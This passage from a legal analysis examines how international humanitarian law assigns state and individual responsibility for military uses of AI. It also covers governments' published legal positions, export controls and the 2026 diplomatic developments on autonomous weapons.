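The second objection is that non-state parties fit the test poorly, because international law covers their responsibility less fully than that of states or individuals. Lewis replies that IHL binds all parties to a conflict equally, so the attributes can apply to an armed group with the necessary changes. His reply works for the attributes that come from IHL. If a rebel group must distinguish civilians from fighters, its drones must allow it to do so. But equality under IHL does not supply the secondary rules, so it is unclear when a fighter's act counts as the group's or what reparation the group would owe. Prosecutors can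 still use the part of the test on individual responsibility against the group's members.

### Whether a missing attribute removes responsibility

The larger difficulty is Lewis's central inference that if a use lacks one of the attributes, nobody could apply responsibility, and the use is therefore arguably impermissible. He says that a use lacking an attribute from Article 57 "would preclude" responsibility, but only that one lacking an attribute of the war crime of bombing undefended places "may arguably" do so.

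Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded town although the weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants and nobody can do so for it. This use lacks attributes that Lewis draws from Article 48, yet the state's responsibility seems unusually clear. Its commander used a weapon that the army could not direct only at military objectives, and the commander's conduct is attributed to the state. Investigators would have to tell civilians from combatants among the dead, but they could do that even if the weapon could not.

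*On Accountability for Violations of International Humanitarian Law Involving AWS* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) treats identifying a breach and attributing it to a state as separate questions. Both are easy to answer in the case of the crowded town. The missing attribute shows that the army could not comply with the law.

Pacholska reaches a similar result with an imaginary military base guarded by an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed the warnings. In one version, the system fires without human confirmation. Pacholska holds the state responsible whatever the commander intended, because a commander breaks the law by using a weapon without being able to foresee that it will attack only lawful targets.

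In the other version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander authorises fire. If nobody could feasibly have checked further, Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say there was no breach, because the mistake was honest and reasonable. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission similarly declined in 2005 to treat damage from shelling as unlawful without evidence of deliberate targeting or other unlawful conduct. Some scholars disagree and read distinction as an objective rule that an attacker can break even through an honest mistake. If Pacholska is right, the gap in responsibility comes from IHL and would be the same if the false information had come only from the sentries.

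This second version is a problem for Lewis because he does not say how well people or machines must identify civilians. If they must identify them perfectly, the defence of the base fails his test even though the commander may have broken no law. If reasonable efforts are enough, the defence passes, but there may still be nobody responsible for the villagers' deaths.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, also finds no "responsibility gap" for states, but takes the worry that an operator may have no real influence more seriously. If an operator supervises a system only formally, Boutin argues, the operator's conduct may be too weak a basis for attribution, and lawyers should look instead to the people who decided to adopt or deploy the system. A state can also be responsible before anyone is harmed. If it keeps developing a system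 after learning that the system cannot comply with the law, it has failed in its duty of diligence.

Boutin argues that attribution requires human conduct to have caused or contributed to the breach, while Pacholska says that no causal link is necessary. Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, rejected factual causation as a basis for attribution, though attribution still rests on human conduct. The dispute matters little for present weapons, because somebody decided to field them. It could matter more if a future system changed its own rules of operation. Pacholska suggests that the law might then treat the system as an agent of the state, partly to avoid blaming a commander who used it with reasonable care. Boutin considers a similar solution but warns that it supports the idea that machines are moral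 or legal persons.

Lewis's inference is more convincing if "applying" responsibility means establishing it in practice. A state can be legally responsible even if nobody can show it, as might be true of the six buildings. Reconstructability and the cessation attributes address this problem. Lewis still needs a reason why a use that outsiders cannot check is unlawful, and cites no rule that makes it so. The Geneva Conventions' duty to respect and ensure respect for IHL might provide that reason. Boutin reads this duty as requiring measures to prevent violations, and an army that cannot discover its violations will struggle to prevent more of them.

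A lawyer applying the test should therefore treat two findings separately. Using a weapon that nobody can direct only at military objectives is unlawful under Article 48, so she doesn't need to argue about responsibility. When nobody can reconstruct what happened, the use may be lawful, but no one can verify that it was.

### Why the inference is stronger for individuals

In criminal law, by contrast, a missing mental element removes responsibility. The relevant crime is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", and under the International Criminal Court's statute a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element. If the officer who approved the bombing of the apartment block sincerely believed it was a depot, he or she would probably be innocent of that crime, and so would the analyst who loaded the old map by accident. Pacholska sees no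 special problem for states but accepts that some military AI may cause difficulties for individual responsibility.

The rules on commanders only partly fill this gap. A military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that he or she only "should have known" about, but forces under the commander's control must have committed those crimes. If none of the subordinates had the necessary intent, it is hard to identify a crime that the commander failed to prevent, and software cannot commit one in their place.

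A known error rate would make the case harder to decide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the commander knew that one nomination in ten was wrong and that the errors were independent. Each building would have a 90% chance of being a depot, but the chance of hitting at least one wrong building in 40 strikes would be over 98%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware that this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander directed each attack at a probable depot and never at a civilian building. The statute does not specify whether judges should consider each strike separately or the whole week's strikes together. Judges could at least learn from good records what error rate the commander had seen.

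Even here, the absence of a guilty person does not make the tool unlawful. An artillery officer who misreads a map in good faith may also commit no crime, but that does not make it unlawful for armies to use maps. A and B could still owe reparation for the apartment block, since the statute does not affect the responsibility of states.

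## Stating legal positions and influencing how others act

In Lewis's first pathway, a government publishes its view of the law, and in his third, it seeks to influence how others act. Both involve others, whereas a government can run his test in private. The abstract in which Lewis names these pathways lists no legal issues or steps under either, but his other texts give some of that detail. His article for Opinio Juris' *AI and Machine Learning Symposium* (2020) suggests topics on which states need positions, such as the legal status of uncrewed ships. His 2022 chapter sets out what outsiders must be able to do to help enforce the law.

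### How a published position affects the law

Customary law forms when states behave consistently and accept that behaviour as law, and official statements are good evidence of what they accept. How states apply a treaty can also affect its meaning if it shows that the parties agree on how to interpret it. Suppose many governments said that commanders may not act on a targeting recommendation without knowing how old its data is, and then behaved accordingly. Lawyers could cite this as evidence that the duty to take precautions requires commanders to know the data's age.

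In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may also be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A state that wants to stay outside a new customary rule must object while the rule is forming and let other states know. Governments therefore have a reason to speak early, although they can't object to targeting software they don't know about.

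Cyber operations give some idea of what to expect. Dozens of states have published views on how international law applies to them. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty that a cyber intrusion could break, and France took the opposite view in 2019. The statements did not settle the matter, but they made clear what the disagreement is about. PILAC warned in 2016 that attempts to agree on special rules for autonomous weapons might meet the same frustrations as those on cyber warfare.

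### Saying more than that the law applies

Almost every state now accepts the minimum position on military AI, which is that international law applies to it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed in Resolution 79/239 that the law applies throughout the technology's life cycle. The vote was 159 to two, with five abstentions, according to Sari and Evans (2026) in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. The resolution also asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Lewis had complained in 2020 that states neglected those uses, but there is no evidence that his work prompted the request.

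Sari and Evans find much less agreement on how the law applies. Part of this disagreement predates AI. For example, attackers must give "effective" advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, but the rule defines neither "effective" nor the circumstances that excuse a failure to warn.

Governments have published more about ethics. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares sets of principles from the United States, Singapore, Britain, NATO and several multilateral processes. About 60 states have endorsed a political declaration that the United States sponsored in 2023. None of these documents is binding. Liivoja thinks some of the principles could help lawyers interpret or develop existing law, but others are hard to use. One summit document calls for military AI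 to be "ethical and human-centric" without explaining "human-centric".

Britain's main guidance on dependable military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, by Sari and Evans's count, and its passages on assurance do not mention law. A government that presents a rule only as ethics has not said that the law requires it, so the statement does little to build customary international law.

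To make its position useful, a government would take one use of AI and state what it thinks a particular rule requires. On risk scores for internment, it might say that an official must decide each case, that a score can never establish necessity by itself, and that internees must be able to challenge the evidence behind the score. It should also say which of these statements describe legal duties and which are only policy. For targeting tools, the specific attributes that Lewis derives in the Moscow article could serve as headings. Addressing each use separately would also save effort, since Sari and Evans expect that software for scheduling vehicle maintenance will rarely engage the law of war, while software that nominates targets almost certainly will.

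Governments have understandable reasons to avoid stating precise legal positions. An opponent can quote a precise statement back at them in court, ministries may disagree, and their lawyers may not know the answer. Armed forces also want to hide what their systems can do. Lewis's 2022 chapter explains that because of this "double black box", outsiders cannot tell what proxies an army uses for legal categories such as direct participation in hostilities, or which parts of its systems depend on which others. Armies usually do no more than repeat in general terms that their people obey the rules.

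Secrecy is a poor excuse for having no legal position. A government can say that commanders must know how old their data is without revealing which satellite supplied it. Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders trying to check whether the government follows its own position.

### The duty to ensure respect

A government's obligation to act on other states' conduct depends largely on Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions. The parties undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions "in all circumstances". Lawyers agree that a state must ensure respect by its own forces but disagree about whether it must do anything about foreign forces.

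The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention says that states may not encourage or assist violations by others and must do what they reasonably can to prevent and stop them. On this reading, how much a state must do depends on its influence and on how serious the violations are. The International Court of Justice similarly said in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory that every state party must ensure compliance, whether or not it is fighting in the conflict.

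The United States rejects the broad reading and says that it promotes compliance by others as a matter of policy. Some scholars also reject that reading, arguing that the drafters in 1949 were mainly thinking of each state's own forces and population. The court's support makes it hard to deny that states have some duty concerning the conduct of others, but how far they must take active steps remains unclear. The ban on assisting violations has a firmer legal basis because the law of state responsibility separately forbids a state from knowingly helping another to commit a wrongful act.

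Even the broad reading does not make every state answerable for every war. A country that supplies a targeting system and trains its operators has much influence over how they use it, while a distant country with no such ties might do enough by protesting.

### What an outsider has to find out

Lewis's 2022 chapter lists six preconditions for people outside an operation, such as another state's legal advisers or the judges of an international court. Suppose an AI tool run by state A relied on an old map, and A's ally, state B, then dropped bombs supplied by state C on the apartment block. C took no part in the operation, and its lawyers want to know what happened.

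Those assessing whether states A and B complied with the law must apply it themselves and not leave the judgment to software. They must find out whether anyone used an AI tool, which the physical damage will not show, and attribute its use to A, B or both. They must also identify the law that binds each state. If B never joined Additional Protocol I, for example, they have to establish whether the same rule exists in customary international law.

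They can then assess whether there was a breach and whether anything excuses it. If there was an unexcused breach, C must help bring about the legal consequences. These include reparation, so somebody must be able to work out what injury the breach caused. Lewis accepts that this may happen through a lawsuit or through private messages between governments.

Lewis argues that the absence of any one precondition may prevent outsiders from helping to ensure respect for the law. That seems too strong for the precondition of discovering that AI was used. C's lawyers could show that B bombed a home full of civilians even if they had never heard of the tool. But they would not know to demand that A update its maps, so the assurances they obtained might be useless. Secrecy hurts them more if the law excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, because A and B hold the evidence of what was reasonable.

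Courts can sometimes work around a lack of direct evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the territory. A court could reason similarly about a state that alone holds the logs, though that would extend the principle.

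### Protests, lawsuits, exports and joint operations

A protest is the easiest step. C can ask B, publicly or privately, how it chose the building, and B can reply that the matter is classified. Asking still has some value because B can no longer say that nobody warned it, and others can't claim that C approved by staying silent.

Lawsuits are harder to bring because the Geneva Conventions do not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about them, so a claimant needs some other basis. Nicaragua relied on one in 2024 when it sued Germany over military supplies to Israel. The court refused to order emergency measures but reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. Even if a case goes ahead, the defendant may refuse to hand over its records on grounds of national security.

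A supplier is in a better position because it can ask for information before delivery. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids a state from exporting arms that it knows the recipient would use for certain war crimes, and requires it to refuse other exports if there is an overriding risk of serious violations. In a 2016 post on Lawfare, Lewis and his co-authors listed arms-transfer law among the fields that war algorithms might affect. The treaty covers categories such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, along with ammunition and some components, but does not mention software, so a targeting program sold separately may fall outside it.

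C can fill the gap with a contract. The contract could require B to keep logs, report suspected errors and use the system only in agreed settings, and C could withhold software updates if B breaks the terms. Allies can impose similar conditions before they share intelligence, aircraft or bases. Secrecy weakens these conditions too, since B may still hide an incident, but missing logs would be a breach that C could act on. These conditions don't work against an adversary that builds its own systems and needs nothing from C.

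### Organisations, armed groups, companies and campaigners

International organisations can both state legal positions and influence how others act. The United Nations can publish states' views side by side and send investigators to places that a government would prefer them not to see. NATO also has to explain its own conduct, because it bought a version of the American Maven system in 2025. In its AI principles, NATO promises to comply with IHL, and with human rights law "as applicable", but does not say when human rights law applies.

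An armed group cannot join the Geneva Conventions, but it can publish rules for its fighters or make a special agreement with its opponent. The Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of groups to sign pledges on issues such as landmines and the protection of children. If a group signed a similar pledge on drones that select targets, commanders and outsiders could hold its fighters to it. The pledge would not directly create customary international law, because the International Law Commission counts mainly the practice of states, and sometimes that of international organisations.

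Companies know more than most outsiders but have fewer duties. Sari and Evans point out that industry has no obligation to ensure that its products comply with the law of war, so a defence ministry may discover late that it must either pay for a redesign or risk breaking the law. Sari and Evans advise Britain's defence ministry to work out what its obligations require and tell developers early.

Suppliers can also withdraw their services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's cloud. This depended on the reporting as well as on the company's power to act, because Microsoft opened its inquiry only after journalists had described the use.

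Campaigners can bring cases as well as gather evidence. In 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel after three organisations sued. The Dutch Supreme Court later ruled that the minister, not the judges, had to reassess the export licence. The case concerned aircraft parts, which are easier to trace than code.

### Geneva and Shenzhen in November 2026

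States have made a little progress since the deadlock of 2020. In May 2023 fourteen delegations, most of them Latin American, proposed a draft CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, and the GGE later worked on its own draft. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed to begin a two-year "elaboration of an international instrument". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

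The word "elaborate" in the Geneva decision leaves room for a treaty. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention also had a mandate to elaborate one, but that mandate used the word "convention" and the Geneva one does not. Most states arrived wanting a legally binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and other countries that have the technology were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express. Campaigners complained that the Geneva mandate "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument". During the conference, Stop Killer Robots gave its count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW works by consensus, so a handful of opponents can still block an agreement.

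The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the next stage should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. He was partly asking for the legal positions in Lewis's first pathway. Governments that have already worked out their views will find it easier to answer.

The understanding between the United States and China is much less detailed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC in a television interview about the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne mentions no written text of the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

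In one interview, Bessent described the human role in military AI in three different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human. If a general orders an offensive and drones then choose every target, that meets the last condition but not the first.

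An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance by its foreign minister about Greenland. But a court would need to know what the presidents promised and whether they meant to be bound, and a treasury secretary's television interview is weak evidence of either. Both governments could provide better evidence by publishing one agreed sentence and saying whether they consider it legally binding.

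In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the channel covers military incidents, they could use it to raise complaints in private messages, which Lewis counts as a way of pursuing responsibility.

### A new treaty or a clearer reading of existing law

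The strongest argument for a treaty is that an accurate enough weapon might comply with existing law, so states that object in principle to machines selecting people as targets need a new prohibition. Delay is also harmful because armies are already using AI in targeting, as the campaigners in Geneva argued.

A treaty alone would not open the double black box. To enforce a rule on human control, outsiders would have to know whether a person or a program chose the target, and that information would be in the attacker's logs. The treaty would therefore have to require states to keep and disclose records, which armed forces may resist more than the prohibition itself. States can also leave treaties when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the convention banning anti-personnel mines.

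Clarifying existing law is quicker than negotiating a new instrument, and it can include governments that refuse to sign anything new. It can also cover detention, aid and legal advice, which an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons would probably omit. But each government may interpret the law to suit its own weapons, and on the hardest points governments may end up recording their disagreement, as they did on sovereignty in cyberspace.

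Lewis's pathways help clarify the law more directly than they help the case for a treaty, since a state can publish a position or attach conditions to an export immediately. They help the case for a treaty mainly by exposing what existing law allows. If a major military power stated openly that a commander may lawfully send out a weapon to find and kill people with no further human decision, supporters of a ban would have a much stronger argument than they have while that power stays silent.
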